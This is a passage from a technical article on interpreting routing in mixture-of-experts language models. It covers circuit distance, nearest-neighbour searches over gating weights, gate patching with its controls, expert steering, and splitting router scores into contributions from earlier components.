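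The matrices can differ even where the layer computes the same function, because a neuron's gating weight depends on the token. Suppose neuron P's gating weight is the token's first coordinate and P reads the second, while neuron Q does the reverse, and both write to the same output vector u. If the router keeps only the neuron with the higher gating weight, it selects P for the token (2, 1) and Q for (1, 2). The circuit distance is 1, and so is the matrix cosine distance, because one matrix reads only the second coordinate and the other only the first. Yet for any token, either neuron would add the product of the two coordinates times u, which is 2u for both tokens here. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues' measure treats such a swap as no change. It cannot cover sgatlin as a whole, because top-k selection is not a polynomial, but it could compare the neurons' quadratic functions while the selection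 is fixed.

Circuit distance is an appropriate measure for studying how the router groups tokens, and it takes little compute, which helps when there are many tokens to compare. Claiming that two circuits do the same thing also requires comparing their matrices or outputs. An analyst can use circuit distance to find candidates and then run these more compute-intensive comparisons only on them, but this will miss circuits that use duplicate neurons, since they never become candidates.

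### Large nonlinear experts

With large nonlinear experts, the gating weights do not determine the circuit, because the frozen factors inside each expert also vary with the token.

The two-neuron expert from the discussion of freezing shows the size of the effect. With a gating weight of 0.5, its frozen matrix for the token (2, 1) is [[0, 0.881], [−0.134, 0]]. If the router selects the same expert with the same gating weight for the token (−2, −1), the matrix is [[0, −0.119], [0.366, 0]]. The circuit distance is 0, but the matrix cosine distance is 1.45, so the matrices point in partly opposite directions. In any layer that runs only one expert per token, circuit distance can only be 0 or 1, however much the computation varies within an expert.

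The analyst can fix the comparison by giving each neuron a coefficient equal to the expert's gating weight times the neuron's frozen factor. These coefficients determine the frozen matrix, and the overlap formula still applies to them. Qwen 1.5-MoE has 90,112 neurons per layer, including those of the shared expert, far below the limit of about 4.2 million for its stream. With random weights, different sets of coefficients would therefore give different matrices. But the analyst must compare 11,264 coefficients per token instead of a few gating weights.

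Research on compressing these models faces the related problem of telling whether two experts are similar enough to merge. One method, M-SMoE, groups experts by their router scores. As *SLEM* (2026) describes it, the method records each expert's scores on a sample of tokens and compares experts by the cosine similarity of those scores. Chen and colleagues object that such scores show which tokens an expert tends to receive, not what it does with them. They run the experts on a sample of text, average each expert's output, and group the experts whose averages are closest. In their tests on Qwen and Mixtral models, this gave better merged models than grouping by router scores or by weights. Merging is a practical test of whether one expert can replace another, so the result supports comparing experts' outputs to judge whether they have the same function.

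A merged model also contains real duplicates. Chen and colleagues leave the router unchanged and send tokens meant for any expert in a group to the merged expert. If the router picks different members of a group for two tokens, the two tokens' gating weights are at a circuit distance of 1, although the same expert processes both.

Averaging each expert's outputs before comparing them can hide differences. Suppose one expert returns (1, 0) and (−1, 0) for two tokens, and another returns (0, 1) and (0, −1). Both averages are zero, but the outputs are perpendicular on each token. *Pruning and Distilling Mixture-of-Experts into Dense Language Models* (2026) defines a similarity measure that avoids this problem. It averages the dot product of the two experts' outputs on each token, then divides by the typical size of the outputs.

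Before that division, the average dot product is also the overlap needed for comparing two sets of gating weights. If G_ij is the average of E_i(x) · E_j(x) over a sample of tokens, then

average |Σ_i Δg_i E_i(x)|² = Σ_i Σ_j Δg_i Δg_j G_ij

An analyst can measure the average change in the layer's output when one set of gating weights replaces another, without requiring linear experts or freezing. This involves running experts on tokens that the router would not have sent to them. Training does not optimize an expert's outputs on such tokens, so two experts that agree on the tokens they normally receive may still look different.

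## Collecting circuits and searching for similar ones

Given a measure of distance between gating weights, an analyst can search for similar circuits. The analyst records the circuits that a model uses on a body of text, then takes a circuit from a new sentence and reads the passages where the model used the most similar circuits. Whatever those passages have in common is a first guess at what the circuit responds to.

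### Building and searching the database

The analyst chooses a layer and a corpus, preferably one the model has not trained on, and runs the model over it. For each token, the analyst stores an entry in a database with the nonzero gating weights, the token and a few words of context, and the model's top predictions for the next token. If 128 neurons are active, the gating weights take up about a kilobyte per token, or about a gigabyte for a million tokens. For a new token, the analyst computes the circuit distance to every entry and reads the closest ones. Clustering the entries gives an overview of the whole layer.

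For example, suppose a layer has four neurons and the new token has gating weights (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0). An entry with (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) uses the same two neurons in different proportions and is at a distance of 0.04. An entry with (0.8, 0, 0.6, 0) shares only the first neuron and is at 0.36, and one with (0, 0, 0.6, 0.8) shares none and is at 1. If all the gating weights were equal, the distance would be the proportion of neurons that the two circuits do not share.

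The stored predictions come from the whole model, including any layers after the one under study, so two entries can have the same predictions for reasons unrelated to this layer's circuit.

Schug tried the procedure on his small four-layer model, which has a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens. He trained it on TinyStories, a collection of short stories in simple language for young children. The stories in his database come from the validation set, so the model was not trained on them.

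### Clusters in the story model

To get an overview, Schug collected the gating weights for 128 stories and plotted them in a plane with UMAP, a method designed to keep each point close to its nearest neighbours in the original space. The plots show only the 100 most frequent tokens. He coloured some of these by group, based on which ones he considered related in meaning.

In the second layer, the larger clusters around the edge belong to punctuation marks. The forms of "to be" group together, and the characters' names form a group near the pronouns. Schug compares the plots for all four layers and finds that names and pronouns have similar circuits after the second layer. He suggests that these circuits operate on a word's role in the sentence. A plot of the third layer on his project page has the same kinds of cluster. He notes that the input tokens explain only some of the structure.

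UMAP is better at preserving which points are neighbours than how far apart they are. It links every point to a fixed number of neighbours and scales the distances around each point separately. A circuit whose closest match is at 0.43 can therefore appear as close to its cluster as one whose closest match is at 0.01. The gaps between clusters are even less reliable. To confirm that names are close to pronouns, an analyst should check the original distances to see whether names are closer to pronouns than to, say, common nouns. Schug does not report this comparison.

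### The neighbours of individual tokens

The nearest-neighbour search avoids the distortion because it uses the circuit distances directly. Schug ran it on a text that includes "big dog named Max. Max had a red collar that he wore every day". He searched in the third layer, where he expected more abstract processing than at the model's input or output. For each token, he lists the ten closest circuits in the database. The table below gives six of these lists.

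| Token | Distances | Tokens with the closest circuits |
|---|---|---|
| big | 0.00 to 0.24 | big (four times), old (twice), long, little, two nouns |
| dog | 0.04 to 0.17 | dog (four times), bunny, kitten (twice), cat, mouse, robot |
| named | 0.32 to 0.52 | named (eight times), was, You |
| Max (first mention) | 0.01 to 0.07 | ten names of people and animals |
| wore | 0.43 to 0.61 | of (four times), could, do, looks, had, wear, protects |
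| day | 0.23 to 0.37 | castle (twice), face, pie, cookies, wardrobe, party, snacks, cheek, juice |

Schug points out that the neighbours of "dog" include other animals. But the tenth neighbour is a robot "made of steel", at a distance of 0.171, almost the same as the mouse at 0.167. All ten passages also introduce a character, and the model ranks "named" first or second among its predictions in each. The circuit may therefore respond to any newly introduced character. An analyst could separate the two explanations by looking up a dog in the middle of a story, where nobody is about to name it, and a robot or a doll in an opening sentence.

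The neighbours of the first "Max" all follow "named" or "called". For the second "Max", which begins a sentence, the closest circuit belongs to the second "Mia" in "a girl named Mia. Mia loved her jewelry". Searching with the same word therefore finds different kinds of passage depending on the word's position.

The word "wore" is at the other extreme. Schug sees no apparent relation in meaning between it and its closest neighbours, though the eighth, at 0.59, comes from the phrase "comfortable clothes to wear". One could also say that most of the ten neighbours are words that usually precede an object, as "wore" does. An analyst who reads ten passages looking for a common property will usually find one, so such a reading needs to be tested on other passages.

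An analyst cannot judge a match by its distance alone. The closest neighbour of "named", at a distance of 0.32, is the same word in "there was a dog named Max", as good a match as one could expect. The closest neighbour of "day" is nearer, at 0.23, but it is "castle". A single cut-off for all tokens would either discard good matches for some words or accept doubtful ones for others.

These results come from one short text, and Schug gives no average over many tokens. A simple way to get one would be to take several thousand tokens and count how many of each token's ten neighbours share its part of speech or top prediction.

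### Similarity without a common meaning

Four of the neighbours of "big" are at a distance of 5.96 × 10^-8, which is effectively zero because it is the gap between 1 and the next smaller number in 32-bit arithmetic. All four passages contain "time, there was a big", and so presumably does the new text, where "big" is the ninth token, as it would be after "Once upon a time, there was a". In a model of this type, a token's vector depends only on that token and those before it. If two stories begin with the same nine tokens, the model therefore performs exactly the same computation on the ninth token of both, and the match would occur even if the router were random. Many children's stories share openings like this, so the analyst should keep only one entry for each distinct preceding text, and check how the results change without entries whose last five or ten tokens are the same as in the new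 text.

Matches can also arise because the router uses some neurons much more often than others. Almost all neurons in the story model are active at some point, but their usage has a Gini coefficient of 0.58. Schug counted each distinct input token only once for this figure, so the unevenness is not just due to common words. Two unrelated tokens are more likely to share a neuron that is often active. If each token activated 8 of 1,600 neurons and all neurons were used equally, two tokens would share 8 × 8/1,600 = 0.04 neurons on average. If usage followed a lognormal distribution with a Gini coefficient of 0.58, the average would be about 0.15. This is too little to explain a distance of 0.1 or 0.2 by itself, but the closest of many thousands of entries would share more neurons than average.

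Product keys increase the number of neurons that two circuits share by chance, because neurons in the same row or column of the grid tend to be active together. Two tokens that both give a row a high score can share several of its neurons at once. Eight shared neurons are therefore weaker evidence that the circuits are related than eight independent matches would be. One way to measure this effect is to feed the router artificial queries with the same mean and covariance as the real ones and see how close their nearest neighbours are.

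### Separating the word from its context

Many clusters could also form because the router sends each word to its own set of neurons. A cluster of full stops would then show only that all full stops are the same token. *OpenMoE* (2024), a report on an early open family of mixture-of-experts models, describes an extreme case in which a token always goes to the same expert, whatever its context. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) disputes that this holds in general. In the first layer of gpt-oss-20b, the word "apple" activates mostly the same experts in everyday text as in text about programming, but the overlap is smaller in later layers.

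Hayashi, Mukunoki and colleagues (2026) made a more detailed measurement in *Layer-wise MoE Routing Locality under Shared-Prefix Code Generation*. They had a Qwen3.5 model with 35 billion parameters, which selects 8 of 256 experts per layer, write a sorting function in C many times from the same prompt. They grouped the 851 finished programs by whether they compiled to identical machine instructions, lined up corresponding positions, and computed the Jaccard similarity of the selected experts, which is the number selected at both positions divided by the number selected at either.

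| Layer | Same token, equivalent programs | Same token, different programs | Different tokens, different programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.828 | 0.709 | 0.101 |
| 14 | 0.618 | 0.485 | 0.223 |
| 38 | 0.616 | 0.401 | 0.118 |
| Average of all 40 | 0.649 | 0.483 | 0.175 |

An average of 0.483 corresponds to about five shared experts out of eight, and 0.175 to just over two. Token identity therefore accounts for much of the similarity at every depth, and most of all in the first layer. Context also matters, since the same token shares more experts across equivalent programs than across different ones.

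Hayashi and colleagues compare these figures with 0.016, the similarity they expect if the router picked experts at random. That baseline is too low. In layer 14, the router selected one expert at 67% of all positions, so two positions picked at random would share that expert about 45% of the time. Under uniformly random selection, they would share an average of only 0.25 experts in total. All the programs also came from a single prompt, and the similarity for different tokens fell from 0.257 just after two programs split to 0.086 some 200 tokens later. Texts that split recently can thus have similar routing even when their preceding words are no longer identical.

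For the story model, a table of each word's average gating weights would be a suitable control. *Semantic Parallelism* (2025) predicts routing in DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B from a similar table, which counts how often each token activates each expert. If a circuit is no closer to its neighbours than to its word's average, the search has found little beyond the word itself. A simpler check is to remove every entry with the same token as the new one and see whether the remaining neighbours still make sense.

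Some of the closest circuits in Schug's results belong to different words. None of the ten closest circuits to "day" belongs to the word "day", although the database contains the phrase "every day" several times. All ten belong to nouns at places where a sentence could end, and the model often predicts a full stop or "and" next. The circuits for the names "Spot" and "Jack" are closer to the circuit for the first "Max" than those for some other instances of "Max". Token identity therefore cannot fully explain the similarity between circuits in the third layer, at least for these words.

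### What the gates add to the residual stream

None of these checks shows whether the search needs the gating weights. The gating weights are a function of z, the vector that enters the layer, so they cannot contain any information about the token beyond what is in z. If similar tokens already have similar vectors in the residual stream, a search on those vectors could return the same dogs, kittens and names. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* finds that similar hidden states tend to use similar experts, which is a reason to expect at least some agreement between the two searches.

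Schug does not compare the circuit distance with the cosine distance between the z vectors. The comparison requires storing z along with the gating weights and running the search once with each distance, using the same database and leaving out the same duplicate prefixes. If the two lists of neighbours are nearly the same, the gates add little to the search, although they still identify the neurons that process the token. If the lists differ, the most informative pairs are those that are far apart in the stream but close in their gating weights, because the router assigns them similar weights despite some difference between them. For example, if "dog" were near only other animals in the stream but near both animals and "robot" in the gating weights, it would suggest that this layer processes characters similarly whatever kind of thing they are.

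The stream has 256 dimensions and the query has 128, so a difference between the two searches could come from the compression alone. *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) deals with a similar problem by reducing the stream to the same number of dimensions as its router representation, using principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions along which the data vary most. The researchers then trained decoders of equal size to recover the router's scores from each representation, and measured what share of the selected experts the decoders identified correctly.

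| Model | From router representation | From principal components |
|---|---|---|
| Granite | 0.999 | 0.798 |
| OLMoE | 0.998 | 0.669 |
| IBM Shared | 0.998 | 0.589 |
| Phi-tiny | 0.989 | 0.405 |

The near-perfect scores in the middle column are unsurprising, because that representation retains what the router uses to choose. The last column is more informative because it shows that the main directions of variation in the stream leave out much of what determines the selection. A search on gating weights could well return different neighbours from a search on the stream, though they might not be easier to interpret. For Schug's model, the analyst could search on the first 128 principal components of z and on the query itself. A further search, using the gating weights of an untrained router applied to the same z vectors, would show how much of the structure depends on what the router has learned.

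Two-dimensional plots need a control too. *Self-Routing* (2026) describes a model whose router takes its scores from designated coordinates of the hidden state. The paper plots these coordinates next to a random set of others, with each point coloured by its top expert, and the routing coordinates form clearer regions. But these coordinates determine the top expert, so some of that separation is guaranteed. Colouring the points by a property that the router does not determine, such as part of speech, would be a stricter test.

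### How often similar circuits recur

A search can only find circuits that are in the database, so it works only if the model reuses similar circuits. Schug does not state how many neurons the story model has, but the rule he uses to size his larger models would give 1,600 per channel at this width and depth. There are about 10^21 ways to choose 8 neurons from 1,600, but 128 stories contain only about 25,000 tokens, at roughly 200 tokens per story.

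Product keys rule out most of those combinations. If a neuron is among the top eight, every neuron with a higher score in the same row or column must be too. In the earlier grid of nine neurons, the top two therefore always share a row or column, which leaves 18 of the 36 possible pairs. For 8 neurons in a 40-by-40 grid, the same rule leaves about 7 × 10^12 combinations. Even for a single channel, that is hundreds of millions of times the number of tokens in the sample.

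A circuit with most of the same neurons may be close enough to count as a match, so the search does not need exact repetition. In Schug's example, the database has much closer matches for formulaic text. "Big", "dog", both mentions of "Max" and the full stop between them belong to a standard opening, and each has a neighbour within 0.05. Towards the end of the sentence, the closest neighbours of "that", "he", "wore", "every" and "day" are between 0.16 and 0.43 away. An analyst could test whether a larger database would help by plotting the typical distance to the nearest neighbour as the number of stories grows. If the curve is still falling, the database is missing circuits that the model uses regularly.

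Matching several layers at once is much harder. *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts* (Gu, Likhomanenko and colleagues, 2026) studied the sequence of top experts that a token passes through in a model with 24 layers and 16 experts per layer, which allows about 10^29 paths. They report that tokens concentrate in a small fraction of these paths, some of which handle mainly punctuation, people's names or verbs of speech. But any sample of text would occupy a tiny fraction of 10^29 paths. On about 7 million tokens, the paths had an entropy of 22.2 bits, equivalent to 4.8 million equally common paths. The maximum, if every token took a different path, would be 22.7 bits. Most paths in the sample must therefore have been rare, and a database of whole paths would seldom contain a match for a new token.

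Gu and colleagues also trained a model whose neighbouring layers share a router and, after a short initial period, restricted it to its 500 most common paths. It averaged 48.9% on a set of language tests, compared with 48.7% without the restriction. A model can evidently learn to work with a few hundred paths, which would make lookup far easier, but anyone analysing an existing model has to work with the paths it already uses. Searching one layer at a time requires much less repetition, although it treats each layer's circuit separately from the rest.

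## Testing a circuit by replacing its gating weights

A nearest-neighbour search shows which tokens receive similar circuits, but not whether the model's output depends on those circuits. Similar tokens tend to receive similar gating weights whether or not the selected neurons affect the output. The neurons may write to directions that no later layer reads, or repeat information that an attention head has already supplied. To test whether a circuit matters, an analyst has to change it and measure the effect on the output.

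### Another input's circuit, the token's own data

In gate patching, the analyst runs the model on a counterfactual input, such as the same sentence with a different noun, and records the gating weights g' at one layer and position. The analyst then runs the model on the original, or clean, input and replaces the gating weights at the same layer and position with g'. In Schug's layer, the clean token's vector z then passes through the counterfactual token's circuit M', so the layer returns M'z instead of Mz. The rest of the model runs as usual.

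A more common experiment is to patch the layer's output, which replaces Mz with M'z'. This changes the circuit and the data together:

M'z' − Mz = (M' − M)z + M(z' − z) + (M' − M)(z' − z)

Gate patching isolates the first term on the right. The second term is the effect of new data in the old circuit, and the third appears only when both the gating weights and the data change. In the earlier circuit of two linear neurons, for example, z = (2, 1) and the gating weights are 0.5 and 0.2. Suppose the counterfactual token is z' = (1, 3), with gating weights 0.1 and 0.6.

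| Gating weights | Data | Layer's output |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | (0.6, 1.0) |
| Counterfactual | Clean (gate patch) | (1.8, 0.2) |
| Clean | Counterfactual | (0.8, 0.5) |
| Counterfactual | Counterfactual (output patch) | (2.4, 0.1) |

The output patch raises the first coordinate by 1.8. The gating weights alone account for 1.2, the data alone for 0.2, and their interaction for the remaining 0.4. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) cites an earlier finding that such interaction effects in patching grow with the distance between the two sets of activations.

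### The normalized indirect effect

To measure what a patch does to the prediction, let m be the logit of the clean sentence's correct word minus the logit of the counterfactual sentence's correct word. The normalized indirect effect is

NIE = (m_patched − m_clean)/(m_counterfactual − m_clean)

Suppose the logit difference is 3 on the clean input, −2 on the counterfactual input, and 1.5 on the clean input after patching. The effect is (1.5 − 3)/(−2 − 3) = 0.3. The patch has moved the logit difference three tenths of the way to its counterfactual value, but the clean answer still has the higher logit.

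The measure can be below 0 or above 1, as *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) points out for a similar score. It is also unstable when m is nearly the same for the two inputs. If the counterfactual difference were 2.9 instead of −2, a patch that lowered m from 3 to 2.8 would have an effect of 2. Analysts should therefore use pairs for which the model gives the right word a clearly higher probability than the wrong one in each sentence.

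### Factual recall in the story model

Schug applied gate patching to simple facts from TinyStories, each linking a noun to an adjective, as in "The turtle was slow". He replaced the gating weights with those from a counterfactual sentence and measured the logit difference between the two adjectives. He patched at either the noun or the last token before the adjective, in one of the model's four layers or in all of them.

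Schug presents the effects in a chart whose axis ends at 0.5 and describes them as moderate. Patching had a stronger effect at the noun than at the last token. The second layer had the strongest effect of any single layer, but patching all layers had a much larger effect. He concludes that the model retrieves the fact as soon as it reaches the noun, and that the circuits of several layers work together to retrieve it.

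The difference in effect between positions may have another explanation. The noun differs between the two sentences, but the last token is "was" in both. The same word tends to keep many of its experts when its context changes, as Hayashi and colleagues found in generated code, so a patch at "was" probably changes the gating weights less than a patch at the noun. That could explain its smaller effect, regardless of where the model retrieves the fact. An analyst could check this by measuring the circuit distance between the two sentences at each position and testing whether the noun still has more effect for a change of the same size.

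Patching the fourth layer at the noun cannot affect the adjective, because no later attention layer can carry the change to the last token. This provides a check on the code, since any nonzero effect would indicate a bug. It also means that patching all layers at the noun has the same effect on the adjective as patching only the first three.

### Random-gate and same-token controls

A patch can have a positive effect just by damaging the layer. In the numerical example, if unsuitable gating weights left the model with no preference between the adjectives, the logit difference would be 0 and the effect 0.6, even though the patch carried no information about the counterfactual noun. If the model's preferences in the two sentences are equally strong, losing the preference completely gives an effect of 0.5, which is the top of Schug's axis. Effects of the size he reports could therefore come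 from damage alone.

A random-gate control tests for this by inserting gating weights from an unrelated token, or by applying the same coefficients to randomly chosen neurons. The counterfactual gating weights should have a clearly larger effect than either replacement. A same-token control uses gating weights from the same word in another sentence, such as "turtle" in a different story. These should have an effect close to zero if the noun's circuit carries the fact. Schug reports neither control. Reporting the two adjectives' logits separately would also help, since damage should lower the clean adjective's logit without specifically raising the other's.

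Experiments on larger models show why these controls matter. In *RouteVerify*, Du, Rossi and Hu (2026) asked nine mixture-of-experts models, including Qwen3-30B-A3B and gpt-oss-120b, to judge whether a step in a written solution was correct. Each of the 290 pairs they used contained two solutions to the same problem, one with an error at that step. While a model read one solution, they replaced its router scores with those from the other, and the router then selected experts as usual.

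Replacing the router scores in all layers changed the judgment in all nine models, and by more than a random change of the same size. In eight of the models, a simple classifier could also tell correct from incorrect steps using the scores. Du and colleagues tested whether the models used this information to judge a step. They kept one solution fixed and replaced its scores with those from either a correct or an incorrect step, both from a different problem. Whether the scores came from the correct or the incorrect step made no detectable difference in any model when they replaced one layer, and a clear difference in only one model when they replaced all layers. The same test found a difference in eight models when they replaced the residual stream after a single layer, so it was sensitive enough to detect one.

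An analyst could apply the same design to the story model by keeping "turtle" in the sentence and substituting the gating weights from "rabbit" in one run and from "snail" in another. If both substitutions made "fast" more likely relative to "slow", the patch would be disrupting the circuit for "turtle" rather than transferring a fact about speed.

### Steering and suppressing single experts

An analyst can also push the router towards a chosen expert or prevent it from selecting one, instead of copying gating weights from another input. Ternovtsii and Bilak did both in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026), using small models with 76 to 84 million parameters trained on Wikipedia text. Each of the eight layers has 1,024 experts, and each expert is a single neuron with a SiLU activation. The models use cosine routing, in which each token has a position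 with 64 coordinates and each expert has a vector called a centroid.

To label the experts, the researchers multiplied each expert's output vector by the model's final matrix to see which words the expert favoured. One expert favoured "before", "after", "prior" and "earlier". They steered a token by adding an expert's centroid at the token's position. To suppress an expert, they set its similarity to minus infinity so the router could not select it. The table gives the relative change in the probability of each category's words on prompts suited to that category.

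| Category | Steering | Suppressing the category's expert | Suppressing a random expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | +191% | −33.7% | 0.0% |
| Places | +41% | −23.2% | 0.0% |
| Numbers | +63% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Discourse words | +7% | −0.4% | 0.0% |

On a more varied set of 44 prompts, steering towards the temporal expert raised the probability of temporal words by a median of 321%. The increase was between 124% and 549% for the middle half of the prompts, and the probability fell on only one prompt.

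The random control for suppression is weak. The router selects at most 12 of the 1,024 experts in a layer, so a randomly chosen expert is almost never active, and blocking an inactive expert changes nothing. A fairer control would block another active expert with a similar gating weight. Ternovtsii and Bilak report no random-centroid control for steering. Neither experiment has a direct equivalent of a same-token control, because the gating weights do not come from another token.

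Adding a centroid changes the token's similarity to every expert in the layer, so the effect of steering cannot be attributed to the target expert alone. In a more precise test, the researchers left the router unchanged and rewrote the geographic expert's output vector. This lowered the probability of geographic words by 46% on relevant prompts and had no effect on control prompts.

They also steered a model with a linear router by adding a constant to one expert's score, and report comparable effects. This kind of causal control therefore does not depend on cosine routing. They again see easier inspection as the advantage of cosine routing.

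### How relative changes can exaggerate

A 321% increase makes a probability 4.21 times as large. It would raise a probability of 0.10 to 0.42, which will often change the next word, but would raise 0.001 only to 0.0042, which almost never will. Ternovtsii and Bilak also report that steering raised the probability of temporal words from 0.17 to 0.49, which is a large effect but an increase of only 188%. The highest percentages probably come from prompts where temporal words were already unlikely.

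Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026) provide a clearer case in *What MoE Routing Controls*. For each layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, they found the expert to which the router most often sent religious words, and they added a constant to that expert's router score in 16 middle layers. They chose this path of experts using Chinese words and measured the effect on English ones, so repeated tokens could not explain the effect. The probability of religious words was 7.1 times as high as with a random path, but it rose only from 0.0012 to 0.0083, and the model's text hardly changed.

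The measured size of a steering effect also depends on the baseline. When Athmaram and colleagues forced a colon in Python code onto the path of a colon in clock times, digits made up 79% of the output. They describe this as 44 times the figure for a random path, which was 1.8%. Without any steering, digits made up 8.7% of the output, so steering increased their share about ninefold. The effect on the text is clear with either baseline.

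Logit differences do not depend on the starting probability in this way. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) recommends including such a measure because patch effects mostly add up in logits, whereas probabilities exaggerate effects near a threshold. In GPT-2 XL, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the last token of a fact's subject looked more important when measured by probability than by logit difference. Schug used the logit difference, so this bias does not explain the stronger effect he found at the noun.

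However, logits measure the strength of a patch's effect, not whether the patch would change what the model writes. On the closely related log-odds scale, the shift from 0.0012 to 0.0083 is 1.9, larger than the 1.5 for the shift from 0.17 to 0.49. An analyst who wants to know both should report both kinds of measure.

### Choosing what to replace

Schug replaces the selection of neurons and their coefficients together. In his layer, an analyst could also replace only the selection and calculate the coefficients from the clean token, because the score r_i · z is defined even for neurons that the router did not select. If a neuron's score is 0.6 for "rabbit" and 0.1 for "turtle", copying the complete gating weights from "rabbit" to "turtle" gives the neuron six times the coefficient that the vector for "turtle" would produce. *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients* (2026) describes an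 experiment that replaces only the selection, in which the researchers exchange active experts for inactive ones in up to three layers and the model recalculates the weights.

Athmaram and colleagues found that both the choice of expert and its gating weight matter. Their usual bias gave the target expert a weight of about 0.96, while the router's top-ranked expert normally has about 0.42. With their weight set to 0.42, the religion experts still raised the probability of religious words to 3.45 times its unsteered value. At 0.125, an equal share among eight experts, the effect disappeared. Random experts did not raise the probability at any weight, and experts similar to the religion experts in output size or frequency of use did not reproduce the full effect.

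With large experts, researchers can also choose whether to patch one expert or the whole selected set. Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, using facts such as which state a road is in. They added noise to the subject's embeddings, then restored parts of a layer's clean output at the last token and measured how much of the logit difference this recovered.

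| Model and layer | Whole layer restored | One expert restored | Advantage over other active experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, layer 44 | 0.90 | 0.46 | +0.40 |
| Mixtral-8x7B, layer 19 | 0.46 | 0.10 | −0.18 |

Lu and colleagues found that in Qwen3, a patch from a different fact had almost no effect (−0.03), so the expert's contribution was specific to the fact. In Mixtral, the expert they had picked did worse than the other active one, but the selected pair did better than random pairs. An analyst who patched only single experts would have missed this. Their results do not isolate the effect of routing, because they restored each expert's contribution to the output, and that contribution depends on the data as well as the gating weight.

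The direction of a patch also determines what it tests. According to *How to use and interpret activation patching*, inserting counterfactual values into a clean run tests whether the clean values were necessary for the answer, and inserting clean values into a counterfactual run tests whether they are sufficient to restore it. If both inputs are ordinary sentences, the analyst can run both tests by swapping their roles.

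### Why gate patching can miss a circuit or mislead

Gate patching changes a neuron's gating weight but not the dot product of its input vector with the token's vector. Suppose a neuron makes "fast" more likely after "rabbit", with a gating weight of 0.6 and a dot product of 3. In the rabbit's sentence, it adds 1.8 times its output vector. If its dot product with the turtle's vector is 0, it still adds nothing when its gating weight is patched into the turtle's sentence, even though it contributes to the fact about rabbits. Patching the layer's output as well would reveal that contribution.

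The opposite error is also possible, because the forced combination of gating weights and data may never occur in normal use. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention push a model's internal vectors outside their natural range, where they can activate pathways that the model does not normally use. A patch may then produce the expected answer through one of these pathways. Researchers disagree about how common this is.

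Backup paths make a circuit look less important than it is. If the second and third layers can each supply the same fact, patching one leaves the other in place. Athmaram and colleagues suggest that backup paths may explain why removing one religion expert, on prompts where the router had selected it, had no reliably larger effect than removing a comparable expert. Backup paths could also explain the much larger effect of patching all layers in the story model, but so could each layer adding a separate part of the fact. If the all-layer effect is well above the sum of the single-layer effects, the layers probably back each other up or interact in some other way.

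Finally, a fact may bypass the feedforward layers. The noun's embedding enters the residual stream, and attention can copy it to the last token, where the final matrix may turn it into a preference for "slow". Gate patching leaves this route intact because it doesn't replace the token's embedding. Schug suggests that his effects may be moderate because facts are held partly in the embeddings. An analyst could test this by changing "turtle" to "rabbit" while keeping the turtle's gating weights in every layer, at the noun and at every later token. If the model still switched to "fast", the embeddings and attention would be enough to change the answer without a change in gating weights.

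## Tracing a routing decision to earlier parts of the model

Gate patching can show that a token's circuit affects the output, but not why the router selected that circuit. To find out why, an analyst can split each router score into one contribution from each earlier component, because the scores are linear in the normalized residual stream.

### Splitting a router score

Let x be the residual stream just before the normalization step of a mixture-of-experts layer:

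x = e + Σ a_c + Σ m_c

Here e is the token's embedding, the a_c are the outputs of all attention layers so far, including the one in the same block, and the m_c are the outputs of earlier feedforward layers. RMS normalization, which many current models use, divides x by its root mean square, RMS(x), and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain γ. If w_i is expert i's row of the router matrix, the expert's score is

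s_i = w_i · (γ ⊙ x)/RMS(x)

RMS(x) depends on all components at once, but with RMS(x) frozen, the score becomes a sum of terms

s_i,c = w_i · (γ ⊙ c)/RMS(x)

where c is the embedding or one of the earlier outputs. These terms add up to the exact score, because the frozen divisor is the one the model used. The analyst can split an attention layer's term further by head and by source token, and a mixture-of-experts layer's term by selected expert. In the last of OLMoE's 16 layers, each expert's score has 377 terms, from the embedding, 256 attention heads and eight experts in each of the 15 earlier layers.

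Freezing RMS(x) causes less error in the router than inside an expert. Dividing by RMS(x) scales every expert's score by the same positive number, so it cannot change their order. An analyst who asks only which experts the router selects can ignore the division, unless the router adds a load-balancing bias after computing the scores.

The same split works for Schug's layer, with the vector r_i in place of w_i. There, a selected neuron's score is also its gating weight, so the terms explain both its selection and its coefficient in the effective circuit.

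### Contributions to the margin

A component can raise an expert's score without helping the router select it, because it may raise the scores of competing experts just as much. What counts is the expert's margin, its score minus the k-th highest score among the other experts. The margin is positive if the router selects the expert and negative if it does not. For a selected expert, the comparison is with the best rejected expert, b, and component c contributes

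s_i,c − s_b,c = (w_i − w_b) · (γ ⊙ c)/RMS(x)

Suppose a router selects one of two experts, and its weight matrix has the row (3, 1) for expert A and (3, −1) for expert B. After normalization, the embedding contributes (1, −0.2) to the residual stream, an attention head contributes (0.2, 0.5), and an earlier expert contributes (−0.1, 0.1).

| Component | Score for A | Score for B | Contribution to A's margin |
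|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 2.8 | 3.2 | −0.4 |
| Attention head | 1.1 | 0.1 | +1.0 |
| Earlier expert | −0.2 | −0.4 | +0.2 |
| Total | 3.7 | 2.9 | +0.8 |

The router selects expert A over expert B. The embedding supplies about three quarters of A's score, but it adds more to B's. Without the attention head, A would score 2.6 and B 2.8, so the router would select B. The earlier expert lowers both scores, but it lowers B's more, which increases A's lead.

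With product keys, part of the margin can cancel. In the earlier grid of nine neurons, the router selected those with scores 9 and 8, and the best rejected neuron scored 6. The top neuron and the rejected one are both in column 1, so their column scores cancel, and the top neuron's margin of 3 comes entirely from the difference between their row scores. To explain that margin, the analyst only has to trace the two row sub-keys.

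Lasy and colleagues apply similar reasoning to sparse-autoencoder features, ranking each feature by an estimate of how much removing it would affect whether the router selects an expert.

### Which components influence the router

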